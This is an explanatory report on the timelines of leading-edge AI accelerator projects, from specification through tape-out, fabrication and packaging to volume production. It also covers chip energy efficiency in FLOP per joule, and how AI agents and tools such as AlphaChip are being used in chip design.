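# How long leading-edge AI chips take to reach production, and how much more energy-efficient they can become

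## What tape-out, volume production and performance per watt mean

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples include NVIDIA's H100, AMD's Instinct chips and Google's TPUs. Each contains transistors, which are electrically controlled switches, connected by metal wires on a piece of silicon. The H100, which NVIDIA announced in 2022, has 80 billion transistors.

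People who forecast the growth of AI want to know how long a new leading-edge chip takes to get from a plan to a customer's data centre, and how much more computing engineers could get out of each unit of electricity. Published answers to both questions vary widely, partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Production" can mean a first batch or steady output in large volumes, and the peak efficiency of the same chip can differ thirtyfold depending on the kind of number it is multiplying.

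### From specification to volume production

NVIDIA and AMD design their accelerators but pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. For leading-edge accelerators, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan. In *The EDA Primer*, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) divide a chip's life into thirteen steps, but caution that in practice many of them overlap or lead back to earlier ones. This section uses fewer, broader stages.

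Planners first write a specification that sets out what the chip is for, how fast it should be, how much power it may draw and how much silicon it may occupy. Architects then split the chip into blocks, engineers write the behaviour of each block as code, and a large verification team tests that code by simulation and, for critical parts, by mathematical proof. Once the team has met its test goals and no serious bug remains open, the company freezes the code. Software then translates the code into logic gates and works out where every gate and wire should sit.

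Tape-out is when the company sends that finished layout to the factory. IEEE's *IC Design* defines it as the delivery of a completed geometric database. A company that announces a tape-out therefore has a finished design but no chip yet.

The foundry turns the file into a mask set, the patterned plates used to print the chip's layers onto silicon with light. An advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars. The factory uses the masks to build many copies of the chip on a wafer, a polished disc of silicon, in thousands of processing steps. Each copy is called a die once it is cut out. Packaging then protects the die and connects it to the rest of the system. AI accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one unit. TSMC's main method is called CoWoS. AMD's MI455X, for instance, spreads 320 billion transistors over 12 logic dies.

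During bring-up, the next stage, engineers put the first packaged chips on test boards, get them running and look for faults. They can work around many faults in the chip's built-in software. Any others force a respin, which involves correcting the design, making new masks and sending the chip through the factory again. Engineers label each version, or stepping, with a letter and a number. A0 is the first silicon, A1 typically changes only some of the metal wiring, and B0 usually needs a full new mask set. When a version passes its tests and enough of the dies on each wafer work, the company starts volume production, making the chip in the quantities customers ordered.

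Wong and colleagues write that A0 silicon rarely goes into production. But AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, told the analyst Ian Cutress in *An Interview with AMD CTO Mark Papermaster* that A0 is the production target for AMD's GPUs in almost every cycle, because a programmable chip is forgiving. He said AMD has typically planned on two passes for its CPUs. Both accounts can be right, since Papermaster was describing a target for one company's GPUs, and Wong and colleagues were describing the usual outcome across the industry. A forecaster still has to allow for an unplanned respin.

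### Three clocks

Time to tape-out runs from the start of a project to the delivery of the layout. Time to volume production runs from the same start until factories and packaging plants are producing chips in the quantities ordered, so it includes time to tape-out. Cadence is the time between successive product releases.

Company announcements blur these stages. In 2026 NVIDIA announced in a press release headline that its Vera Rubin platform was ramping into "full production", but stated further down that production shipments would begin in the fall. AMD (2026) described Helios, its rack of 72 accelerators, as in production at its launch in July. OpenAI, one of the main customers, expected to bring its first Helios racks online in the fourth quarter and to speed up deployment throughout 2027. A forecaster could record the arrival of Helios as July 2026, late 2026 or some point in 2027,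 and be off by a year.

Release cadence causes the larger confusion, because a new accelerator takes far longer to make than the year between releases. In October 2023 NVIDIA used a slide to promise investors a move "from two-year rhythm to one-year rhythm", as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Roadmap Hints At An Annual GPU Architecture Release Cadence* reported, and AMD now plans annual releases through 2030. A SemiWiki forum post about Intel's practice, admittedly a weak source, gives figures that add up to three to four and a half years from the start of detailed design to products in customers' hands.

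Companies reconcile long projects with annual releases by running several projects at once. Here is an imaginary company whose chips each take three years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | design | design | make and test | **ships** | | |
| Chip B | | design | design | make and test | **ships** | |
| Chip C | | | design | design | make and test | **ships** |

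From year 4 onwards, customers see a new chip every year, though each one takes at least three years to develop. In general, a company whose projects last *T* years must run about *T*/*C* of them at once to release a chip every *C* years. Adding engineers can therefore shorten the time between releases without making any single project faster. This may have happened at NVIDIA, whose CPU development cycle has gone from four years to two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). The journalist guesses that this is because the company added a design team.

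Chip companies develop successive product generations at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps 2027 AI plans* quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying in June 2025 that the company was "already deep in the development" of its 2027 system, when its 2026 products were still unreleased. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) likewise reports that AMD is set to tape out new server silicon every year. Annual products also differ in how much is new. NVIDIA introduces a new GPU architecture only every couple of years and updates the family in between, so Rubin (2026) is followed by Rubin Ultra (2027) before Feynman (2028) replaces both.

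Cadence is how often a better chip goes on sale, while the length of a project determines how old the ideas in that chip are. In the table, a circuit invented in year 4 is too late for Chip B and probably too late for Chip C, whose design is already half finished.

### Power, energy and FLOP per joule

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Performance per watt is a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, divided by its power, in joules per second. The seconds cancel, so the result is in FLOP per joule.

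For the H100, a white paper by NVIDIA (2022) lists about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and a power limit of 700 watts:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second ÷ 700 joules per second ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

Turned upside down, that is 0.7 picojoules (0.7 × 10⁻¹² joules) for each operation.

Repeating the calculation with the figure on NVIDIA's current product page, 1,979 trillion operations a second, gives twice the result. The page marks that figure with an asterisk, which means "with sparsity" according to the Tübingen ML Cloud's documentation, and without sparsity the figure halves. Sparsity is a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern, and the higher figure counts the skipped multiplications as done. The ordinary, or dense, figure is safer for comparisons.

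The 0.7 picojoules become heat as the processor's circuits charge and discharge their wires. Nearly all of today's processors use CMOS circuits, in which a wire at the supply voltage *V* represents a 1 and a wire at zero volts represents a 0. Each wire, together with the transistors it feeds, has a capacitance *C*, which is the amount of charge it holds per volt. To raise the wire from zero to *V*, the power supply must deliver a charge *CV* at voltage *V*, which takes *CV*² of energy. Half of that energy is stored on the wire, and the other half becomes heat in the transistor through which the current flows. When the circuit switches the wire back to zero, the stored half becomes heat too. Each charge or discharge therefore gives off ½*CV*² of heat, and a full cycle gives off *CV*².

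A full cycle uses about 0.56 femtojoules if the capacitance is one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads), roughly that of a few micrometres of wire, and the supply is 0.75 volts, which Wong and colleagues use as a typical value. The H100's 0.7 picojoules is enough for about 1,250 such cycles. With that energy, the chip has to do the arithmetic, fetch the numbers, run its clock and supply the current that leaks through transistors even when they are idle.

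Because *V* is squared, lowering the supply voltage by 10%, to 0.675 volts, cuts the switching energy by 19%. However, transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage. Capacitance grows with the length of a wire, so sending a signal farther takes more energy.

### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits represent a number and what each bit is for. FP16 uses sixteen: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the digits. FP8 uses eight, and the H100 supports two versions. One has four exponent bits and three for the digits, while the other has five and two, which gives it a wider range but less precision. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction to the chip (2022), FP8 halves the storage and doubles the throughput compared with FP16. A model can lose accuracy at this lower precision, so the H100 can switch between FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic from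 layer to layer.

Efficiency figures depend heavily on numerical precision. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, lists the H100's dense peak rates as 66.9 trillion FLOP per second in FP64, 989.4 trillion in FP16 and 1,978.9 trillion in FP8. At 700 watts, those rates equal about 0.1, 1.4 and 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule.

A change of number format can thus look like an improvement in the technology. NVIDIA advertised the H100 as having about six times the peak throughput of its predecessor, the A100, but that compares FP8 on the H100 with FP16 on the A100, which did not support FP8. With FP16 on both chips, the ratio is 3.2. The power limit also rose from 400 to 700 watts, so FP16 operations per joule rose by a factor of about 1.8.

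### Peak and delivered efficiency

All these figures are peak values. Each is the chip's maximum speed, with every arithmetic unit busy on every clock cycle, divided by its maximum power. The two maximums do not necessarily occur at the same time.

Some workloads run close to a chip's peak speed. Lockwood estimates that supercomputers built from H100s deliver 55 to 59 trillion FP64 operations a second per GPU, or 82 to 88% of peak, on HPL, a benchmark that solves a huge system of linear equations. But HPL consists almost entirely of large matrix multiplications, which the chip's fastest units are designed to do.

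A language model that writes a reply for a single user is near the other extreme. For each token, or word fragment, the chip must read essentially all the model's weights from memory, and it uses each two-byte FP16 weight for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. The H100's memory supplies 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the chip can do at most 3.35 trillion operations a second, about 0.3% of its peak. It would need to do nearly 300 operations per byte to reach that peak. Operators get closer by serving many users together, so that each reading of the weights is used for many replies. The chip also draws less power while its arithmetic units are idle, which offsets part of the loss of efficiency.

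GPUs account for only about 40% of the power that AI data centres use, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At that share, 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule at the chip works out to a little under 0.6 trillion per joule for the whole data centre, even with the GPUs running at their peak.

### Efficiency in chips that ship

A more efficient chip saves energy only once it is installed and running. Suppose a new accelerator does the same work as existing ones with half the energy. If it handles a tenth of the world's AI computation, the total energy used for AI computation is only 5% lower than it would otherwise be. The rest of the saving comes only as factories produce more of the chips and customers install them.

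The delay also means that designers must aim beyond the efficiency of today's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.7 over a three-year project. A team that started today and matched the best accelerator now on sale would therefore release a chip with little more than a third of the efficiency that the trend implies for its release date.

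## Designing a chip up to tape-out

Design is the longest part of most chip projects, and nearly all of it happens on computers. Chip companies rarely publish how long each step takes, so most of the available figures come from the trade press and companies that sell design software.

### From specification to frozen code

Architects start from the specification and write a performance model, a program that simulates the proposed chip roughly enough to run quickly. They use it to try out variations. Wong and colleagues describe teams changing the size of each unit and the width of the connections between units to find the improvements that need the fewest resources. For example, an H100 generating a reply for one user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so a model of it would show almost no benefit from doubling the arithmetic units. The architects give other engineers a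 block diagram, an area budget for each block and the data rate each connection must sustain. Those engineers can start coding the settled blocks while the architects are still modelling the rest.

Engineers next write the register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually in the language SystemVerilog. A register is a small circuit that holds bits between one tick of the chip's clock and the next. RTL code specifies what each register will hold after the next tick, based on what they all hold now. It resembles software, but it describes circuits that all work at once. Each result must reach its register before the next tick, which at 5 GHz allows 0.2 nanoseconds. The slowest path between registers therefore limits the clock speed for every circuit that shares the clock. When a calculation takes too long, engineers split it over several ticks.

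Different teams can design different blocks at the same time if they have agreed how the blocks connect. Synopsys, one of the three main vendors of design software, uses a baseline of four to six months for a team to turn a specification into verified RTL, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). An accelerator with many interacting blocks will probably take longer.

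Verification starts as soon as the first block has code to test. Engineers use the RTL and the specification to build a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and compares its outputs with those of a separate reference model. They define which inputs are legal, and the software generates millions of random legal cases, including combinations nobody would have thought to try. For a few critical properties, they use formal verification, in which software proves that no input can violate the property. These proofs become unmanageable for blocks that process wide streams of data, so engineers still rely mostly on simulation.

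Simulation is slow, but engineers can test faster by loading the design into an emulator, a large array of reprogrammable chips that copies the design's circuits. Wong and colleagues estimate that emulators run at about 50 million ticks a second, roughly 1,000 times as fast as simulation on a CPU. At those speeds, a test of a trillion ticks would take nearly eight months in simulation and under six hours in an emulator. A finished chip running at 2 GHz runs a trillion ticks in just over eight minutes, so a rare fault can go undetected through years of testing and still appear on the chip's first day. Siemens (2026), which sells prototyping hardware, announced in April that it and NVIDIA had run trillions of ticks within days, before the first chips were made. Emulators also let programmers write the chip's firmware and drivers, and even start up an operating system, months before the chip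 arrives from the factory.

The verification team tracks coverage, the share of the code and planned scenarios that its tests have exercised. The team reaches 90% quickly, but covering the rest can take weeks of writing tests for obscure cases, and the company can't freeze the RTL until that work is done.

Wong and colleagues estimate that verification takes up to 70% of total project effort. *Design Conductor* (2026) cites estimates that it accounts for over half of total spending. Krishna, Krishna and Chin, who wrote the paper, work at Verkor, a company that builds AI agents for chip design.

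### From frozen code to layout

Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from the foundry's library of ready-made cells, which has tens of thousands of entries for TSMC's N2 process. A second program proves that the netlist behaves as the RTL does, and engineers rerun it after every later change.

Physical design turns the netlist into a physical layout. Engineers first draw a floorplan, which fixes the positions of the large blocks. Software then places the gates, builds the network that carries the clock signal to every register at nearly the same moment, and routes the wires, which can fill 19 layers of metal in an AI processor. Packing gates closely shortens the wires between them but can leave too little room for them all. The software therefore measures the delays in each attempt, resizes some gates,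 moves others and tries again.

Rob Knoth of Cadence, another of the three big vendors, told Tom's Hardware that some of these runs take days to weeks of computing. If each pass took two weeks and a layout needed six passes, physical design would last three months no matter how many engineers the company hired. Companies save time by laying out several blocks at once and by starting layout before the RTL is finished, though they must redo some layout when the code changes.

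Sign-off is the final set of checks before tape-out. Software calculates the delay along every path and checks that signals arrive neither too early nor too late. It repeats the calculation for chips that turn out faster or slower than intended, for supply voltages above and below nominal, and for high and low temperatures. Engineers also check that the voltage does not drop too far where many transistors switch together, and that currents will not gradually damage the wires. Other programs check that the layout matches the netlist and follows the foundry's geometric rules, which can fill a manual of more than 1,000 pages. At tape-out, the company sends the final layout file to the foundry.

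Engineers can't sign off the whole chip until its last block is ready, and a failure sends them back to earlier stages. They can repair a small logic error by rewiring spare gates left in the layout. To fix a larger one, they have to change the RTL, then repeat synthesis, layout and verification for at least part of the chip. Krishna and colleagues call this kind of last-minute change the most expensive and painful part of chip design.

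### Why published totals disagree

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 18 months as a typical time from RTL to bring-up at advanced nodes. This excludes the initial architecture work but includes manufacturing the first chips, which takes roughly two to four months. That leaves 14 to 16 months from RTL to tape-out.

Other totals have vaguer boundaries. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an investment commentary republished by a Chinese business site, puts the design cycle at 18 to 24 months without defining its start or end. Krishna and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that a new leading-edge design takes 18 to 36 months to bring to market. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) gave the same range for reaching tape-out, although manufacture, bring-up and any respins come between tape-out and market.

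| Published figure | Starts at | Ends at | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 months | specification | verified RTL | Synopsys, in Tom's Hardware |
| about 18 months | RTL | bring-up | *Defying Moore* |
| 18–24 months | undefined | undefined | Huxiu |
| 18–36 months | architecture | tape-out | Krishna and colleagues, May 2026 |
| 18–36 months | undefined | market | Krishna and colleagues, March 2026 |
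| 3–4.5 years | detailed design | customers | SemiWiki forum post on Intel |

Most of these figures are compatible when measured from the same starting point. Assuming architecture work takes six months to a year before serious coding begins, a project that needs 14 to 16 months from RTL to tape-out takes 20 to 28 months in all. That is within the 18 to 36 months that Krishna and colleagues give for the same stages. The 18-month figure suits a project whose architecture is already settled, so a forecaster who applies it to a newly announced chip programme will expect the chip too soon.

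### Reused blocks and design partners

Only about 20 to 30% of the RTL in most large chips is custom, according to Wong and colleagues. The rest comes from the company's earlier chips or from suppliers that license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores, memory controllers and the circuits that send data off the chip. The supplier of a licensed block has already tested the block itself. Licensing a controller for PCIe, a standard connection between chips, costs a fraction of what a company would spend on a dedicated team to build one and prove that it meets the standard.

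Reusing blocks saves less work than might be expected from the percentages. The team still has to test how the blocks work together, and many of the hardest bugs arise from these interactions. Each block also has to suit the manufacturing process, and suppliers need several months to prepare their blocks for a new process. Foundries therefore give suppliers early access to technical data on the process.

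A company that is new to chip design can also hire an experienced partner. Broadcom, for instance, lets customers use its high-speed connection circuits when it handles the rest of their design. A partner knows which obscure cases caused trouble in earlier projects, and so which tests to write first. OpenAI worked with Broadcom on Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, and the chip reached tape-out nine months after initial design.

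No one can measure the time saved directly, because companies do not build the same chip both with and without help. But Krishna and colleagues note that design teams typically start with an existing design. Their range of 18 to 36 months therefore already includes much of the benefit of reuse, and subtracting that benefit from the range would count it twice.

### The 2026 verification survey

Siemens EDA, the third big vendor of design software, surveys the industry every two years with Wilson Research Group. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) covers 604 people. Of these, 320 worked on IC/ASICs, chips whose circuits are fixed at the factory, and 284 worked on FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after buying them.

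In a Siemens EDA survey, only 5% of IC/ASIC participants reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version of the chip was good enough to go into production. That was down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification took an average of 49% of project time for IC/ASIC projects and 51% for FPGA projects, and most projects were behind schedule. In the 2024 edition of the survey, 75% were late, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

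Five per cent of 320 is 16 projects. If everyone answered the question, random sampling error would be about 2.4 percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of more than nine points. A change in who took part could explain some of it. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that more participants now work on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right the first time.

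Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* quotes a Siemens executive's first-silicon success rates of 32% for 2020, 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024, but Siemens changed how it recruited participants between the last two surveys. Up to 2022 it drew them from industry lists, including the membership of its own Verification Academy. Since 2024 an outside sample provider has found them and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises caution with exact comparisons across that change, and adds that many people skipped certain questions in 2024.

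Siemens also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells tools to prevent such failures. Flaherty reports the fall in first-silicon success alongside news of Siemens's AI verification tools. The figures may still be right, but nobody has checked them against companies' own project records.

Not every respin is a failure. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four, a Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering, and companies that make chips for their own use may budget for them from the start. Harry Foster, who runs the survey, argues in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that the data support no single explanation for the decline. He points to the growing number of ways in which hardware, firmware, power management and security features can interfere with one another.

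The survey covers many kinds of chips, on old and new processes, so its 5% figure should not be taken as the chance that NVIDIA's next GPU will work first time. AMD, for example, aims to sell the first silicon of its GPUs. The figure is more relevant to newcomers. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline in the 2024 survey was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including large cloud providers. A forecast for a company's first accelerator should include at least one respin.

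### AI in layout, and the dispute over AlphaChip

Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%. At those rates, the effort needed for each new chip rises by 25% a year, doubling roughly every three years. Companies have turned to AI partly to help productivity keep up with complexity.

Design-software companies first applied AI to layout, because software can score a layout automatically. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many arrangements, gets a score for each and gradually learns which choices score well. Synopsys introduced such a tool, DSO.ai, in 2020. By 2024, Synopsys and Cadence had announced that customers had completed hundreds of designs with their AI tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

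The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021. The program places a chip's large memory blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. The team first trains it on other layouts, a step called pre-training, so that it can handle a new one quickly. The team wrote that it produced floorplans in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers.

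Other researchers disputed this. In 2023, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code along with their own reconstruction of the missing parts. They found that a commercial tool from Cadence and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better than Google's method. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher who worked at Synopsys, argued that Google had withheld data and code that outsiders needed to check its claims. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had skipped pre-training, used far less computing power and stopped training too early.

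The disagreement is largely about pre-training. AlphaChip's main attraction is learning from earlier chips, so a test without pre-training does not test the whole method. But Google had pre-trained it on confidential designs that outsiders could not use. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that AlphaChip had helped lay out three generations of TPUs. That shows the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than the best alternatives. Even if AlphaChip clearly outperformed those alternatives, it would shorten only one step of physical design.

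### AI for code, verification and debugging

Language models made AI useful at earlier stages, because RTL and testbenches are text. The newest tools are agents, which write or change code, run an existing simulator on it, read the results and try again. Existing software still determines whether a design passes. Much of the time saved comes from triage, which means sorting through failed tests to find their causes. Engineers used to do this by hand between runs.

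Vendors report large gains from their agents. Cadence says its agents cut a typical verification loop from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys says its agents reach validated RTL up to 50 times as fast as its earlier tools. Tom's Hardware notes that these are the vendors' own figures and that they measure different things against different baselines. Synopsys repeated its 50-fold claim in a September 2026 announcement, which also quoted a customer, Fujitsu, as seeing a 10 to 30% productivity gain when writing RTL. For the whole path from specification to verified RTL, Synopsys claims a much smaller speedup of two times, and up to five times in selected cases.

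Gains in physical design are harder to find because the agent has to wait for the layout software. An agent that gets simulator results in minutes can try hundreds of ideas in a week. If each layout run takes two days, it can try three or four, unless the company pays for many runs in parallel.

AI can also improve the circuits themselves. OpenAI used it to optimise arithmetic units in Jalapeño, and Tom's Hardware reports improvements of 56% over human designs for a 16-bit multiplier and 21% for a block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers. The area of the chip's matrix units, which consist largely of such circuits, fell by 10%.

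Speeding up one step can shorten a project by at most the time that step used to take. Suppose verification takes 49% of an 18-month project and nothing else can proceed during it. If agents made verification 40 times as fast, the project would still take more than nine months. In practice, verification overlaps with other work, so the saving would be smaller.

Most design teams now use some AI. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of the 604 participants reported using it in verification beyond trials and pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work. The 82.8% is high partly because the survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI. The leading uses were debugging, generating tests and analysing coverage. The main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, the availability and quality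 of data, and trust in the results, but not cost. First-silicon success fell over the two years in which AI agents reached the market, so there is no sign yet in the survey that AI is preventing respins.

### Autonomous design agents

In 2026 several groups had agents carry a design most of the way from an idea to a layout. Krishna and colleagues gave their system, Design Conductor, a 219-word description of a simple processor, and it produced several complete layouts within 12 hours. The best ran at 1.48 GHz, short of the specified 1.6 GHz, and performed about as well as an Intel laptop chip from 2011.

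In May, the second version of the same team's system designed VerTQ, which compresses the working memory that a language model builds up as it reads and writes. The system started from a published algorithm and about a page of instructions, and took 80 hours. VerTQ contains 5,129 arithmetic units and runs on an FPGA. A startup called Architect Labs followed in August with Redwood, an accelerator that runs models with over a billion parameters. Two human architects wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then generated and verified the design on its own.

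| Design | Time taken | Silicon area | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a small CPU | 12 hours | 0.0028 mm², without caches | ASAP7, a 7 nm design kit for research |
| Encryption core | about 48 hours | 0.11 mm² | ASAP7 |
| VerTQ | 80 hours | 5.7 mm² (estimate) | TSMC 16 nm (estimate); runs on an FPGA |
| Redwood | under two weeks | – | Samsung 8 nm (projected); runs on an FPGA |

None of these designs had gone to a factory when its makers announced it, and ASAP7 is a teaching and research kit that no factory uses to make chips. The designs are also small. About 300,000 copies of the VerCore CPU, or 150 of VerTQ, would fit on an 858 mm² die, the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

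Testing was lighter than a commercial chip would need. Krishna and colleagues told the system to leave all error handling out of VerTQ, and a shortage of servers limited their full-model test to a context of 64 tokens, whereas real conversations can run to many thousands. The agents caught some of their own mistakes, including a formula for exponentials that was too inaccurate for certain inputs. As with human teams, verification and timing took most of the effort.

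The first version of Design Conductor sometimes treated RTL like ordinary software. In one case it assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter signal path, and it corrected the mistake only by using the timing software's reports. It also needed very precise instructions. The second version can write its own specifications, and the team now says human review is the main bottleneck.

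Agents have begun to design analogue circuits too. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), one agent holds the specification and assigns work to others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Separate agents propose, simulate and sign off the circuits, so no agent approves its own work.

Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with such systems will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. They sell the system, and they are extrapolating from designs less than a hundredth the size of a large accelerator die. The prediction also depends on people reviewing and approving work much faster than they do now. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* reports that Synopsys plans to release its own long-running agents by the end of 2026, but engineers will still handle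 the approval checkpoints. A better test will come when a factory makes a chip that an agent designed. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reports that the company expected AI-generated designs to tape out on leading-edge processes before the end of 2026.

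## From tape-out to volume production

AI agents may shorten the time it takes to design a chip, but after tape-out the schedule depends mainly on the machines that print, test and assemble it. TSMC needs roughly three to four months to make a wafer on its newest processes, and testing and packaging the finished dies takes about ten more weeks. A company usually does all this at least twice, once for samples and once for the chips it sells.

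### Masks and layers

The foundry cannot copy the layout straight onto the masks, because light blurs patterns this small. As Wong and colleagues explain, software distorts the shapes on each mask to cancel the blur and adds extra shapes too fine to print. Mask makers then write each mask and inspect it closely, since a flaw would appear on every die. Foundries seldom publish how long this takes. The factory can start wafers as soon as it has the masks for the bottom layers, because it won't need the others for weeks.

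The factory builds each chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors and finishing with the wires. For a typical layer, one machine deposits a thin film over the wafer and another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through the mask, and a developer washes away the chemical where the light fell. An etching machine then removes the uncovered film. Other machines clean and polish the surface, check that the new pattern lines up with the one beneath it, and look for defects. The factory then repeats these steps for the next layer. It cannot make the layers in parallel because each one sits on the one below.

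Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts the total at about 5,000 steps, an average of one every 28 minutes over 14 weeks. Printing with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the most expensive step, takes very little of this time. In 2021 SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* expected TSMC's N3 process to need 30 to 35 EUV exposures per wafer, and estimated that ten EUV machines could handle about 15,000 wafers a month. That works out to just under a minute per exposure, or about half an hour per wafer.

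### Why wafers wait

Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis that analyses data from wafer fabrication, found that half of the products spent more than 70% of their time there waiting.

One reason is that a wafer returns to the same kinds of machine dozens of times, so each machine has a queue of wafers at many different stages. The foundry could shorten the queues by leaving machines idle more often, but an EUV machine costs about $150 million, and idle time is expensive. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one machine and random arrivals and processing times, the average time a job spends at the machine is

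time at machine = processing time ÷ (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the fraction of time the machine is busy. A machine that is busy half the time doubles the processing time. At 80% the multiple is five, and at 90% it is ten. Factories have several machines of each kind, which shortens the queues, but waiting still rises steeply as the machines approach full use.

Wafers also travel in lots of 25. If a machine takes one minute per wafer, each wafer spends another 24 minutes waiting for the rest of its lot.

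A contributor to the SemiWiki forum, summarising published estimates, put the total time at one to two days per mask layer, three to five times the processing time alone. Processing would therefore take 5 to 16 hours per layer. A chip with 80 mask layers, an assumed but plausible number for these processes, would take 80 to 160 days in total.

Better scheduling can reduce the waiting time. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared a machine-learning scheduler with standard rules in a simulated factory. For one product, wafers took about 3.7 times the theoretical minimum time under the standard rules and 2.6 times under the learned scheduler. TSMC probably has less to gain, because it already uses optimisation software to schedule its machines.

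### Cycle times at 5, 3 and 2 nanometres

Cycle time is how long a wafer spends in the factory. The published figures for TSMC's recent processes come from analysts and a competitor. In 2021, SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put N5 at about three months and expected N3 to take much longer, but gave no number. *TSMC Roadmap Update* (Shilov, 2021) reports that N5 uses EUV for 14 layers and N3 uses it for more. For N2, PC Gamer's *TSMC's next-gen 2nm silicon is reportedly on track for later this year* reports an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis of about 14 weeks, plus a couple of months for packaging. Rapidus, a new Japanese foundry, gives 120 days as typical for 2 nm and says it will cut this to 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (Van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company plans to begin mass production in 2027.

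| Process | Weeks in the factory | Source |
|---|---|---|
| N5 | about 13 | SemiAnalysis |
| N3 | more than 13 | SemiAnalysis |
| N2 | about 14 | Patel, in PC Gamer |
| 2 nm, typical | about 17 | Rapidus, in van Gerven |
| 2 nm, Rapidus target | about 7 | Rapidus, in van Gerven |
| 2 nm, Rapidus target for urgent orders | about 2 | Rapidus, in van Gerven |

Patel's 14 weeks for N2 is hard to reconcile with the expectation that N3 would take much longer than three months. TSMC may have sped up since 2021, or that expectation, formed before N3 was in volume production, may have been too pessimistic. Rapidus markets itself on speed, so it has a reason to quote a high figure for other manufacturers. Wong and colleagues give three to four months, which covers both N2 estimates, but Patel is a co-author, so this doesn't independently support the 14 weeks. They also write that first silicon typically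 arrives 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out, which is less than their figure for fabrication alone and may describe simpler processes. For an accelerator on N3 or N2, 14 weeks is a reasonable central estimate and 17 weeks a cautious one.

Rapidus plans to save time by processing wafers one at a time at every step instead of in batches. Its 15-day target would still be remarkable, because it allows four and a half hours for each of 80 layers, slightly less than the lowest estimate of processing time without any waiting.

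### Priority lots

A customer can pay for its wafers to skip the queues. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) describes the usual order at each machine. Wafers go first if they must reach the next step within a time limit or else repeat the previous one. Priority batches come next, with super-hot lots ahead of hot lots, followed by everyone else's wafers. For the most urgent orders, staff carry the wafers by hand and often keep machines idle for them, according to *New Metric*, a newsletter from INFICON, which supplies chip factories.

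Wong and colleagues estimate that priority saves several weeks. If waiting takes up 70% of a 14-week cycle, priority could save at most about ten weeks, because processing takes the other four.

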